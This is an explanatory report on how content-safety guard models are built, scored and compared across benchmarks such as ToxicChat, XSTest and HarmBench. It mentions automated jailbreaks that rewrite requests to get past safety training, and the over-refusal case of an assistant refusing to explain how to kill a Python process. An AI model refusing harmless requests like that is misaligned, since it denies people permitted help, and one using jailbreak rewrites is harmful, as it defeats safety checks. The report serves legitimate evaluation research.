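# Evaluating content-safety classifiers: benchmarks, generalisation across datasets and explanations of verdicts

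## What a guard model does and how its verdicts are scored

A guard model is a classifier that reads what people ask an AI system, or what the system answers, and decides whether the content is harmful. Companies that build products on large language models use guard models to filter content going into or out of the main model. A guard's verdict is the label it gives, usually "safe" or "unsafe", sometimes with a category such as violence or self-harm. The policy is the set of written rules that define harmful content. Because the guard is separate from the main model, an operator can replace the guard or change the policy without retraining the main model.

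### Position and tasks

Qwen, which develops the Qwen3Guard family of guard models, describes a typical arrangement. The user's prompt goes to the assistant and the guard at the same time. The guard labels the prompt, and the surrounding software either halts the conversation or lets it continue. If it continues, the guard checks each token (a word or a fragment of one) as the assistant writes it. Many other guards wait for the complete response, which is simpler, but if the product displays answers as the model writes them, the user may have read the harmful part before the guard gives its verdict.

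A guard model usually assigns three yes-or-no labels, which *GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) defines formally: whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response refuses the request. A safe prompt can receive a harmful response. In an example from *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo. More often, the prompt is harmful and the response is safe, as when someone asks for bomb-making instructions and the assistant declines.

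Refusal needs its own label because a harmless response can be either an answer or a refusal. If a user asks how to kill a Python process (a running computer program), an assistant can answer properly or wrongly refuse because it does not help with violence, and both responses are harmless. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) used this example in *WildGuard* to explain why a harm classifier cannot measure over-refusal. They also tried inferring refusal from harm, by counting every harmful response as compliance and every safe one as refusal. Llama Guard 2, a leading open guard of the time, scored 64.1 out of 100 this way on F1, an accuracy measure explained below, while their own guard, trained directly on refusals, scored 92.8. Several later guards, including Qwen3Guard, report refusal on a separate line of their output.

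When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, a guard has a fourth thing to check, the reasoning trace. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for guards on such models, requires a verdict on the trace, the prompt and the final response.

### Two designs

An encoder reads the whole text at once and turns it into a list of numbers, from which a small final layer computes a score for each label. It produces a verdict in one pass through the network, without generating any text. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) built and released a recent example, LeanGuard. It has 395 million parameters, which is small by current standards, and three parallel final layers, one each for prompt harm, response harm, and refusal or compliance.

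The other design is a generative model, the kind that powers a chatbot, trained to write its verdict as text. Llama Guard, which Meta released in December 2023, was the first well-known guard of this type. Inan and colleagues started from a language model with 7 billion parameters and trained it on about 10,500 prompts with their responses, three quarters of a set that Meta's red team (staff who probe models for weaknesses) had labelled. The input contains the policy, as a numbered list of categories with descriptions; an instruction to judge either the user or the assistant; the conversation; and the required output format. The first token of the output is "safe" or "unsafe". If it is "unsafe", a second line lists the categories violated.

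Putting the policy in the input was the lasting idea because it lets an operator edit the rules without retraining the model. This works only if the model uses the rules it receives. Llama Guard's training encouraged this by deleting the violated category from the policy in some harmful examples and changing the correct answer to "safe".

A generative guard does have a score, although the user normally sees only a word. Before writing a token the model assigns a probability to every possible token, and the probability of "unsafe" can serve as the score. *TWGuard* (2026), a study of a guard adapted to a local linguistic context, recovers scores from Llama Guard's architecture this way. *Shieldstral* (2026) goes further and presents a guard that answers a single yes-or-no question about the content, such as whether it promotes violence. The software reads off the model's raw values for "yes"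 and "no" and computes

score = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no)),

where z_yes and z_no are those raw values. The result lies between 0 and 1, and the guard flags the content above 0.5. Shieldstral is generative by origin but needs only one pass, so the line between the two designs is less sharp than it was in 2023.

Some generative guards write reasoning or an explanation as well as a label. GuardReasoner writes its reasoning steps before its verdict. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) gives the risk category in its first token and then writes an explanation only on request.

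Guards take longer when they write more, because they generate tokens one at a time. Na estimates that a reasoning guard with 1.24 billion parameters needs roughly a hundred times the computation of LeanGuard. That estimate assumes a full pass over the input for every token written, which ordinary serving software avoids by storing intermediate results, so the real gap is probably smaller. Measured delay is a better guide. In the timings that *RealGuard* (2026) reports, Llama Guard 3 wrote about 3 tokens per item and took 29 milliseconds, while Roblox Guard 1.0 wrote about 54 and took 244 milliseconds. The two guards differ in more than output length, but a quarter-second delay on every message matters to a service with heavy traffic. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) argues on the same grounds for using encoders as a first stage of filtering.

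### From scores to metrics

To turn a score into a verdict someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which the guard flags an item. Once the threshold is fixed, every item in a labelled test set falls into one of four groups. Suppose a test set holds 500 harmful and 500 harmless items, and a guard sorts them like this:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 450 | 50 | 500 |
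| Harmless | 25 | 475 | 500 |

Recall is the share of harmful items that the guard flags, here 450 of 500, or 90%. Some papers call it the true-positive rate, and others report its complement, the false-negative rate, here 10%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the guard wrongly flags: 25 of 500, or 5%. Precision looks at the flagged pile instead and asks how much of it is really harmful. The pile holds 475 items, of which 450 are harmful, so precision is 94.7%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall,

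F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which comes to 92.3%. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a guard cannot buy a high F1 with excellent recall and dreadful precision.

Precision follows from the other quantities. Write r for recall, f for the false-positive rate and p for prevalence, the share of all items that are harmful. Out of every item tested, a fraction pr is harmful and flagged, and a fraction (1 − p)f is harmless and flagged. Hence

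precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f).

With p = 0.5, r = 0.9 and f = 0.05, this gives a precision of 0.45 / 0.475, the same 94.7%. Recall is calculated only from harmful items and the false-positive rate only from harmless ones, so changing the mix of the two does not change either rate. Precision and F1 depend on the mix, and both fall when harmful content is rare.

A guard that flags everything in the balanced set above has 100% recall and 50% precision, for an F1 of 66.7%, so a score in the sixties on such a set may mean very little. F1 also weights precision and recall equally, which may not match an operator's priorities. If a higher threshold cuts recall to 80% and the false positive rate to 1%, F1 drops to 88.4%, but a service that loses customers with every wrongly blocked message might well prefer the new setting.

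Papers also calculate F1 in different ways. In this report, F1 is for the harmful class unless stated otherwise, and for refusals in the refusal task. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026), a study of attacks that hide instructions in a model's input, uses macro-F1, the average of the F1 for harmful items and the F1 for harmless ones. Papers also differ in how they average scores across datasets. Liu and colleagues weight each dataset by its size, so ToxicChat, one of their six prompt datasets, makes up about 41% of the prompt average (2,853 of 6,987 items).

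All of these numbers apply to a single threshold. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve covers every threshold by plotting recall against the false-positive rate at each one. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 1 for a guard that scores every harmful item above every harmless one, and 0.5 for a guard that scores at random.

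Much of the area under the ROC curve covers settings nobody would use, such as a false-positive rate of 60%, so the prompt-injection study also gives recall at fixed false-positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. Two guards with equal areas can differ considerably in recall at 1%, where a busy service would want to operate. Another summary is the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall across thresholds. Unlike the ROC area, this area depends on prevalence, and random scores give a value roughly equal to the share of harmful items.

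### What can change between datasets

A test is in-domain when its items come from the same source as the training data, and out-of-domain when they come from a different one. The Llama Guard team split its labelled data at random, using three quarters for training and one quarter for testing. On the in-domain test prompts, the guard scored 0.945 for area under the precision-recall curve. On two out-of-domain public datasets built by other groups, it scored 0.847 (OpenAI's moderation set) and 0.626 (ToxicChat). The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) shows a similar gap for its successor, Llama Guard 4, with an F1 of 73.5 on the OpenAI set and 51.3 on ToxicChat.

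Whether a dataset is in-domain or out-of-domain depends on the guard being tested. GuardReasoner's training corpus includes the training portions of ToxicChat, WildGuard, Aegis and BeaverTails, and its benchmarks include test portions of all four. ToxicChat is therefore in-domain for GuardReasoner, but it is out-of-domain for Llama Guard. A table that lists both guards' ToxicChat scores in the same column does not show this difference.

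A guard model's score can drop from one dataset to another for at least three reasons, which statisticians have named. *Shift Happens* (2021) defines dataset shift as any change in the joint distribution of inputs X and labels Y, meaning how often each combination of text and label occurs.

In covariate shift, the kind of text, P(X), changes while the rule for labelling it, P(Y | X), stays the same. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of training on posts from one social media platform and testing on posts from another. For a guard model, the shift might be from short, blunt requests to long role-play prompts that hide the request.

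Prevalence, P(Y), may change between datasets while the mix of items within the harmful and harmless classes, P(X | Y), stays the same. The standard term is prior probability shift, and *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) notes that "prevalence shift" and "label shift" mean the same thing. Under this shift, recall and the false-positive rate should not change, and the precision formula gives the new precision from the new prevalence.

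The policy behind the labels may also change, so that identical text gets a different label. This is concept shift, a change in P(Y | X). *Shieldstral* points out that content suitable for a cybersecurity researchers' tool could do serious harm on a mental health platform. Safety datasets disagree in the same way. *CourtGuard* (2026), which presents a guard meant to adapt to new policies, audited samples from several benchmarks and reversed labels that contradicted its own operating policy. It notes that a reversal does not make the original label wrong.

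Besides "safe" and "unsafe", Qwen3Guard has a middle verdict, "controversial", for content on which reasonable policies differ. Strict mode counts controversial items as unsafe, and loose mode counts them as safe. Because the model and test items are the same in both modes, comparing the two modes' scores gives a rough idea of how much the policy can matter.

| Qwen3Guard 8B, F1 on prompts | Strict | Loose |
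|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |

Each mode outscores the other by about 14 or 15 points on one of the two datasets. Differences in prevalence, as well as policy, may account for part of this gap, because strict mode flags more items and extra flags lower precision more when harmful items are scarce. Prevalence in the training data also matters. The Qwen team found that doubling the share of safe training examples made the model more permissive on borderline items.

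In real comparisons all three usually change together, since a new dataset tends to bring new text, a new mix and a new policy. Distinguishing them is still useful because the remedies differ. More varied training text may help with new text, and a new threshold may help with a new mix, but neither will make a guard's verdicts match a policy it has not been given.

### Explanations of verdicts

Explanations of a guard's verdict take two main forms. One is evidence phrases, the words in the input that the guard marks as the reason for its verdict. Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, built an encoder with two final layers, one that classifies the prompt and one that labels each word as part of the explanation or not. The word labels have to depend on context, because "kill" is evidence of harm in a question about killing a person but not in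 one about killing a computer process.

Training such a guard requires word-level labels, which safety datasets lack. The two researchers used GPT-4o-mini to produce them. For each prompt, they asked it to explain why the prompt was safe and also why it was unsafe, and to list the responsible words each time. They kept labels only for prompts where the model accepted the true premise and rejected the false one, and only for words that appeared in both lists.

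A rationale is a written explanation of a verdict. GuardReasoner writes its rationale before the verdict, so the rationale may or may not have influenced the verdict. YuFeng-XGuard gives the verdict first, which means its rationale cannot have influenced the verdict but may still describe the cause correctly.

Either form of explanation can be good in two different senses. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. They describe an imaginary system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the system worked.

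Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that human judges cannot measure faithfulness. People can tell whether an explanation makes sense to them, but they do not know what happened inside the model; if they did, they would not need the explanation. Comparing highlights with words that people have marked has the same problem, because it rewards the model for giving the reasons a person would give. Islam and Surdeanu had people check their synthetic word labels and found good agreement, which is evidence of plausibility. They tested faithfulness with a different method.

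The way developers train guards to explain their verdicts gives some reason for caution. To create GuardReasoner's training data, Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o each prompt and response together with the correct labels and had it write the steps in between, so the guard learned from justifications of answers that were already known. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that when systems learn to explain from written explanations, plausibility dominates and nothing guarantees faithfulness. Evidence phrases also call for caution. In Islam and Surdeanu's design, the two final layers share an encoder, but the verdict is not computed from the marked words alone, so it could in principle rest on others.

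The explanations may still be true. Jacovi and Goldberg think that probably no method can produce perfectly faithful explanations, because an explanation simplifies the process it describes. They would rather researchers measure how faithful an explanation is, for which models and on which inputs. A fairly direct way to measure this for evidence phrases is to delete the marked words and see whether the verdict changes.

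## The public test sets and how their labels were made

Most published scores for guard models come from ten public datasets, whose makers wanted to test different things. Some contain messages from real users, some contain text that language models wrote, and a few have no harmless prompts. In the table, "mixed" means a set has both harmful and harmless items.

| Set | Text | Source of labels | Items usually scored | Harmful | Built to test |
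|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | Web pages and model-written text | OpenAI's annotators | 1,680 | Mixed | OpenAI's own content categories |
| ToxicChat | Users' prompts to a public chatbot | Four researchers, after an automatic filter | 2,853 | About 13% | Toxicity in real chatbot use |
| Aegis 1.0 | Human-written prompts, some from attack collections | 12 annotators | 359 | Mixed | NVIDIA's risk categories |
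| Aegis 2.0 | Conversations between people and models | People, plus a jury of language models for responses | 1,964 prompts, 813 responses | 46% of responses | A revised NVIDIA taxonomy |
| WildGuardMix | Synthetic and real conversations, plain and adversarial | Several people per item | 1,725 | 17% of responses | Prompt harm, response harm and refusal |
| BeaverTails | Prompts from safety datasets, answers from a small model | People | 3,021 | 57% | Harm in responses, apart from helpfulness |
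| SafeRLHF | BeaverTails prompts with two answers each | People comparing the answers | 2,000 | Mixed | Which answer is less harmful |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests, and responses to attacks | Prompts harmful by design | 239 prompts, 602 responses | 100% of prompts | Whether models resist attacks |
| SimpleSafetyTests | Short requests about severe harms | Harmful by design | 100 | 100% | Whether models refuse clear dangers |
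| XSTest | Prompts with alarming words, and contrasting unsafe ones | Safe or unsafe by design | 450 prompts, 446 responses | 44% of prompts | Exaggerated caution |

Most of the sizes are for the versions in *RealGuard*, which covers every set except Aegis 2.0. The Aegis 2.0 sizes come from *ExpGuard* (2026), which presents a guard for specialised fields. The harmful shares for BeaverTails, WildGuardMix and Aegis 2.0 are calculated from counts in *ADTGuard* (2026), a paper on checking responses as a model writes them. *ADTGuard*'s version of Aegis 2.0 has 852 items, slightly more than *ExpGuard*'s.

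### Where the text comes from

Most of the text in OpenAI Moderation was probably never part of a chat, though guard papers usually treat the dataset as a set of prompts. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, took the text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and from language models. They did not release their test data from OpenAI's real traffic, for privacy and legal reasons.

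*ToxicChat* is closer to the input a guard receives in use. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) sampled prompts that people had typed into a demo of Vicuna, an open chatbot, over two weeks in spring 2023. To save labour, they first ran the prompts through Perspective API, an existing toxicity detector, and labelled those with very low scores as harmless. They estimated from trial data that this filter would miss one toxic prompt in 48. Two people read each remaining prompt, and the group discussed every disagreement until it agreed on a label. The researchers also used GPT-4 to look for toxic prompts they had overlooked.

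Of the 10,166 prompts in the finished dataset, 7.1% are toxic. The usual test set of 2,853 prompts has a higher share of toxic prompts because it leaves out those that the filter passed. About 720 of the roughly 5,700 hand-labelled prompts are toxic, or about 13%.

The content of a response set depends on which model wrote the answers. BeaverTails uses answers from Alpaca-7B, an early and weakly safeguarded chatbot, which helps explain why more than half of them are harmful. In WildGuardMix, only 284 of the 1,709 labelled test responses are harmful. HarmBench's response items involve automated jailbreaks, which rewrite a request to get past a model's safety training. *SafeRoute* (2025), which presents a method for choosing between a small and a large guard model, reports its HarmBench results separately for eight such attacks.

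Two papers that name the same dataset may not have tested the same items. *AprielGuard* (2025), which describes a guard from the software company ServiceNow, uses 4,975 ToxicChat prompts, apparently almost the whole test half. A smaller version of the test set has roughly 2,100 fewer prompts. The extra prompts in the larger version are nearly all harmless, so they can add false alarms but hardly any correct flags. Llama Guard 4 has an F1 of 51 on the smaller version and 43 on the larger one, and Qwen3Guard 8B in strict mode has 69 and 63.

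The gap is much wider for SafeRLHF. Llama Guard 3 has an F1 of 44.9 on the 2,000 items in *RealGuard*. *FanarGuard* (2025), a paper on an Arabic-language guard, reports 89 for the same model on 16,422 English items from SafeRLHF, as does *AprielGuard* on a version of similar size. These samples are too large for chance to explain a 44-point difference. The versions probably differ in how labels for single answers were derived from comparisons between two answers, or in their mix of items.

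Descriptions of the sets also need checking, because papers give different sizes for the same set. *GSPR* (2025), on a guard that reasons about policies, gives Aegis 1.0 as 26,000 annotated interactions, while *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) gives about 11,000 examples. The second paper also gives WildGuardMix's test set as 5,000 labelled examples, while *RSafe* (2025), on another reasoning guard, gives 1,725. The WildGuardMix figures probably differ because one counts labels and the other counts items, since each item has three labels, or about 5,200 in total.

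### Harmful-only sets and the opposite error

SimpleSafetyTests and the prompt part of HarmBench contain only harmful items. A guard that flags everything therefore scores 100% on recall, precision and F1, because there are no harmless items for it to flag by mistake. A good score on these sets shows that a guard flags blatantly harmful requests, but not whether it also flags harmless ones.

With precision fixed at 100%, F1 depends only on recall r:

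F1 = 2r / (1 + r).

On a test set that contains only harmful items, F1 is higher than recall for any guard that catches some of the items and misses others. ShieldGemma 27B, a guard from Google, has an F1 of 57.3 on HarmBench prompts in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, so it caught only about 40% of them. *AprielGuard* reports plain recall for such sets, which is easier to interpret.

The two harmful-only sets affect an overall score more or less depending on how the sets are weighted. *RealGuard* weights each set by size, so these two, with 339 of its 6,956 prompts, make up about 5% of its average. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* weights its seven prompt sets equally, so the same two make up 29%. SimpleSafetyTests is also so small that a single prompt changes recall by one percentage point.

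XSTest measures false alarms. *OneShield* (2025), a paper on IBM's guard system, describes it as a set of 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. The safe prompts contain words that also have a harmful sense, like the earlier question about killing a Python process. The key measure is the false-positive rate on the safe prompts. The guard that flags everything gets a perfect score on SimpleSafetyTests but has a false-positive rate of 100% on XSTest.

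Many guard papers report a single F1 over XSTest's safe and unsafe prompts, which obscures how often a guard flags safe ones. A guard that catches all 200 unsafe prompts but flags 25 safe ones has an F1 of 94.1. A guard that misses 22 unsafe prompts but flags no safe ones has an F1 of 94.2. The scores are nearly equal, although only the first guard has the fault XSTest was meant to expose.

Other papers use XSTest-Response, a derived set for which the WildGuard team had language models answer the XSTest prompts. The guard judges these answers, which moves the test further from its original purpose. *Poly-Guard* (2025), which introduces a dataset built from domain-specific policies, criticises earlier benchmarks for also having too few difficult harmless items.

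### Conflicting policies

A question about where to buy illegal drugs would count as harmful in SimpleSafetyTests, which has a category for illegal and highly regulated items. OpenAI Moderation has five main categories: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. *PolyGuard* (2025), which presents a guard for 17 languages and is unrelated to the similarly named dataset above, counts an OpenAI item as unsafe if any category applies. A plain question about buying drugs fits none of them, so it would count as safe. A guard that gives the question the same verdict in both sets must be wrong on one of them.

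*PolyGuard* also had to label two multilingual datasets that lacked suitable verdicts. It used GPT-4o to label each text twice, once under Llama Guard 3's policy and once under that of Aegis 1.0, because the instructions influence the labels. Most benchmarks provide only one set of labels, and it is easy to forget which policy those labels follow.

Datasets also divide harms into different categories, which makes comparison harder. One may have a single category for violence where another separates threats, weapons and help with crimes, and ToxicChat has no harm categories beyond toxicity and jailbreaking. ServiceNow's *AprielGuard* considers category-by-category comparisons of guards unreliable for this reason. It therefore reduces every safety label to safe or unsafe, and scores attacks on the model as a separate yes-or-no question. A guard then gets credit for flagging a threat whether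 it calls the threat violence or harassment.

The GuardZoo benchmark provides some evidence for this choice. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) assembled it from nine datasets, including five of those in the table, and merged their categories into 15 new ones. Llama Guard 3 (8B) reached an F1 of 69.9 for detecting unsafe items, but only 13.8 when it had to name the categories. After training on GuardZoo's labels, it reached 90.5 and 70.4 on held-out items from the same sources. Since the category score rose by far more, unfamiliar category definitions probably caused much of the original failure.

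Reducing the labels to two removes disagreements over names, but on the drug question the datasets still disagree over whether the content is harmful.

### Scoring Qwen3Guard's middle verdict

Qwen3Guard's middle verdict, "controversial", comes from disagreement between models. The Qwen team split its training data into two halves and trained a pair of models on each, using different proportions of safe and unsafe examples so that one model leaned towards "unsafe" and the other towards "safe". Each pair then labelled the half it had not seen, and items on which its verdicts conflicted were labelled controversial. The label therefore marks text close to the models' decision boundary, which probably overlaps with the text that people disagree about but need not match it.

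*RealGuard* gives F1 for the 8B model with controversial items counted as unsafe (strict) and as safe (loose).

| Set | Items | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat, prompts | 2,853 | 68.54 | 82.67 |
| WildGuardMix, prompts | 1,725 | 89.65 | 86.58 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,680 | 68.41 | 81.24 |
| Aegis 1.0 | 359 | 91.58 | 76.19 |
| HarmBench, prompts | 239 | 100.00 | 98.51 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 99.50 | 97.44 |
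| All prompts, weighted by size | 6,956 | 76.46 | 83.72 |
| BeaverTails | 3,021 | 86.51 | 85.36 |
| SafeRLHF | 2,000 | 70.85 | 63.44 |
| WildGuardMix, responses | 1,725 | 79.34 | 79.70 |
| HarmBench, responses | 602 | 87.06 | 86.68 |
| XSTest-Response | 446 | 92.12 | 93.67 |
| All responses, weighted by size | 7,794 | 81.27 | 79.06 |

On prompts, loose mode scores 7.3 points higher than strict mode overall, although it does better on only two of the six sets. Those two, ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation, hold 65% of the prompts. If all six sets counted equally, the gap would shrink to 0.8 points, with averages of 86.3 for strict and 87.1 for loose. The overall gain therefore reflects the policies of the two largest sets more than any general superiority of loose mode.

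Loose mode also misses more than four times as many of the prompts labelled harmful in the datasets. Weighted in the same way, recall on prompts falls from 94.9% to 78.0%, while accuracy, the share of all verdicts that match the labels, rises from 85.8% to 91.4%. An operator who compared only F1 scores would choose the mode that misses more harmful prompts.

On responses, strict mode leads instead, by 2.2 points. Most of that lead comes from SafeRLHF, and the differences on the other four sets are smaller. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* likewise finds that datasets disagree more about prompts than about responses. It suggests that some benchmarks label a borderline prompt safe because the assistant may still answer it safely, while others label it unsafe so that it is stopped before it reaches the assistant. With a response, there is no later step to rely on. The report acknowledges that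 this explanation is a guess, but it fits the stricter labels in Aegis and the more permissive ones in OpenAI Moderation.

The Qwen team also trained a 4B version without the middle verdict. It scored 71.1 on ToxicChat, where the three-verdict version at the same stage of development scored 66.2 in strict mode and 80.9 in loose mode. On Aegis 1.0 it scored 86.1, again between the strict (90.9) and loose (75.3) scores. The team concludes that guards with only two verdicts struggle to fit datasets with different standards. But a two-verdict guard can still change its threshold if it gives a usable score, so adding a middle verdict is one of several remedies.

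Qwen3Guard's overall averages need careful reading for the same reason. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives the 8B model an average of 90.0 on English prompts, using the better of its strict and loose mode scores on each benchmark. With one mode used throughout, the scores in the same table average 86.2 (strict) or 86.3 (loose), both slightly below the 87.0 of *PolyGuard*'s guard. An operator can reasonably choose the mode that matches its own policy, but choosing by test score gives Qwen3Guard two attempts at each test set when the other guards had one.

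### Annotator disagreement and label error

Even people who apply the same policy disagree. In a trial for ToxicChat, Lin and colleagues labelled the same 720 prompts and reached 96.11% agreement. Much of that agreement could arise by chance, because only 7.22% of the prompts were toxic. Two people who each flagged that share at random would agree on 86.6% of the prompts.

Markov and colleagues warn against plain agreement because, when harmful items are rare, the many easy harmless ones raise the figure. In their quality checks, they drew 10 items per category that annotators had labelled as undesired and 10 that the model scored as likely to be undesired. They then calculated the annotators' F1 against an auditor's labels.

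The same can be done roughly for ToxicChat. If d is the share of items on which two sets of labels differ, and h and g are the shares that each marks as harmful, then

F1 = 1 − d / (h + g).

With d = 3.89% and h = g = 7.22%, one annotator scored against another's labels, as a guard would be, would get an F1 of about 73. This assumes that the published figure is the average agreement between two annotators. If it is the share of prompts on which all four agreed, F1 would be higher.

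A guard can score above 73 without being better than people at the task, because the final ToxicChat labels went through discussion and a second check that single annotators' labels did not. Trained researchers disagree so much over which prompts are toxic that a lead of one or two points on ToxicChat is weak evidence that one guard is better than another.

Labels can be wrong even when annotators agree. Markov and colleagues still found mislabelled examples after detailed instructions and regular audits. To find these, they split their data in half, trained a model on each half and used it to score the other. They then audited a sample of the items where the model's prediction differed from the label, and relabelled all such items if more than 30% of the sample was mislabelled.

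Builders of recent benchmarks have relabelled older sets on a larger scale. *Omni-UBench* (2026), a benchmark for guards that also handle images, audio and video, reports that its source datasets vary substantially in annotation quality and label standards. Its makers kept compatible labels and had several language models re-annotate the rest. People corrected the items on which agreement was low.

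Mo and colleagues gave all 32,460 GuardZoo items to three models from different companies (Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku). The models disagreed on the verdict or on at least one category for 12,327 items (38%), which then went to human annotators.

The 38% does not measure how often the original labels were wrong, because three models can all label a message unsafe but differ on whether it is hate speech, unethical behaviour or both. More than a third of GuardZoo's unsafe items belong to several categories. The procedure could also miss errors, because no human had to decide a label when all three models gave the same one. To measure the error rate, careful reviewers would have to apply the original policy and count the original verdicts they overturned.

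Without such a count, these sets have no measured ceiling, but the formula above shows how sensitive each one is to label errors. If 1% of a set's labels were wrong, equally often in both directions, a guard that always gave the correct verdict would lose about 0.9 points of F1 on BeaverTails, where 57% of the items are harmful, and about 4 points on the usual version of ToxicChat, where 13% are harmful.

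## Comparisons of released guard models on shared test sets

Most published scores come from papers that introduce a new guard model, and the new model usually scores highest. In at least three comparisons, the evaluators did not rank a guard of their own.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre built GuardBench, which Elias Bassani and Ignacio Sanchez presented in November 2024. It combines 40 datasets, five of them new, and tests guards in German, French, Italian and Spanish as well as English. A public leaderboard followed in 2025. According to IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*, IBM's Granite Guardian models took six of the top ten places with scores of up to 86%, while the best guard from another company scored 82%. The article is publicity for IBM, which did not build the benchmark. The ranking is now mostly of historical interest because it includes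 none of the guards that lead the 2026 tables discussed below.

*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) compares 14 open models on 79,331 items. All three researchers work at Domyn, a company with no guard in the comparison. They took items from four datasets and kept those that fit eight kinds of harm, such as violence, threats and profanity. RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of web text, supplies 85% of the items and every harmless one. Its labels come from Perspective API, the toxicity detector that the makers of ToxicChat used as a first filter. An item counts as harmful if its highest toxicity score is above 0.5, so the study largely measures how well guards agree with an older classifier.

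The third comparison, *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, comes from Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models. NVIDIA was a partner and several of its Nemotron guards were tested, but the firm states that it did the analysis independently. Each guard judged the same 7,232 prompts: 5,083 from ToxicChat, 1,699 from WildGuardMix and 450 from XSTest. The firm did not test the guards on responses. It reports an average F1 and plots recall against specificity, the share of harmless prompts that a guard lets through. It names no single best guard because the choice depends on how much each kind of error harms the product.

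### Recall and over-flagging

Harsh and colleagues rank the guards by recall, which they call the critical metric because missing harmful content is more dangerous than blocking harmless content. However, a guard can raise its recall by flagging more content indiscriminately. The false-positive rates below, derived from the published recall and precision, make it possible to check how much this matters.

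| Guard | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 4B, strict | 84.0 | 46 | 75.6 |
| Nemotron Safety 8B | 77.3 | 31 | 76.1 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 68.8 | 25 | 72.6 |
| PoliteGuard | 58.7 | 54 | 57.8 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B, loose | 46.8 | 7 | 61.3 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 45.5 | 12 | 58.6 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 33.3 | 11 | 46.8 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 24.9 | 7 | 38.0 |
| A guard that flags everything | 100 | 100 | 70.7 |

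(The study's confusion matrices imply higher false-positive rates for most guards, such as 39% for Nemotron, but they do not fit its own precision and accuracy figures.)

Qwen3Guard ranks first because the researchers counted its "controversial" verdicts as unsafe, and it would have ranked tenth if they had counted them as safe. It gave this middle verdict to 37% of the harmful items and 39% of the harmless ones, so the verdict hardly separated the two groups. Counting these verdicts as unsafe still raised F1 by 14 points, because more than half of the benchmark is harmful and F1 does not count harmless items that a guard correctly passes.

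Intel built PoliteGuard to recognise impolite text, and it flags harmless items almost as often as harmful ones. It still has higher recall than Llama Guard 4 and GPT-OSS-Safeguard, OpenAI's open guard. A guard that flagged everything would rank first on recall, and its F1 would be higher than that of eight of the 14 real guards.

The objection therefore holds, though an operator may still have good reason to accept many false alarms. Compared with Nemotron, strict Qwen3Guard catches 6.7 points more of the harmful items and flags 14.8 points more of the harmless ones. With p for prevalence, it is the better choice if

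cost of a miss / cost of a false alarm > (14.8 / 6.7) × (1 − p) / p.

In this benchmark, 54.7% of the items are harmful, so a miss has to be about 1.8 times as bad as a false alarm. If only 1% were harmful, it would have to be about 220 times as bad.

Comparing guards with similar false-positive rates is fairer. Qwen3Guard in its loose mode and GPT-OSS-Safeguard both flag about 7% of the harmless items, but Qwen3Guard detects nearly twice as many of the harmful ones. Qwen3Guard also detects slightly more harmful items than ShieldGemma, with fewer false positives. These comparisons are better evidence for Qwen3Guard than its first place on recall.

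The false-positive rates are probably higher than they would be on ordinary messages, because more than half of the items labelled harmless have Perspective scores between 0.4 and 0.5, just under the cut-off. The choice of cut-off also affects the ranking on F1. Strict Qwen3Guard drops from first at a cut-off of 0.3 to tenth at 0.7, where only 24% of the items count as harmful. Harsh and colleagues tried values across this range and describe the ranking as stable, but this is true of the top places on recall, not of F1.

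The study also concludes that larger guards are not safer. The correlation between recall and the logarithm of model size is 0.21, but with only 14 models the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.4 to 0.7. The results are therefore consistent with a moderately strong tendency for larger models to have higher recall. The sample also includes small classifiers for hate speech and politeness, which were built for different tasks.

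### The leading guards in 2026

The two most recent comparisons, both from papers published in the second half of 2026, each place the paper's own guard first or tied for first. In *RealGuard*, by researchers at Xiamen University and the University of Science and Technology of China, the new 8B guard has an average F1 of 84.91. Qwen3Guard in loose mode has 84.52 (4B) and 84.50 (8B), and GuardReasoner 8B has 83.95.

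In *Shieldstral*, Mistral reports an average of 84.9 on text for its 3B guard model, level with GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B. The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models* gives scores of 84.0 for Qwen3Guard 8B, 83.3 for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 and 69.1 for Llama Guard 4.

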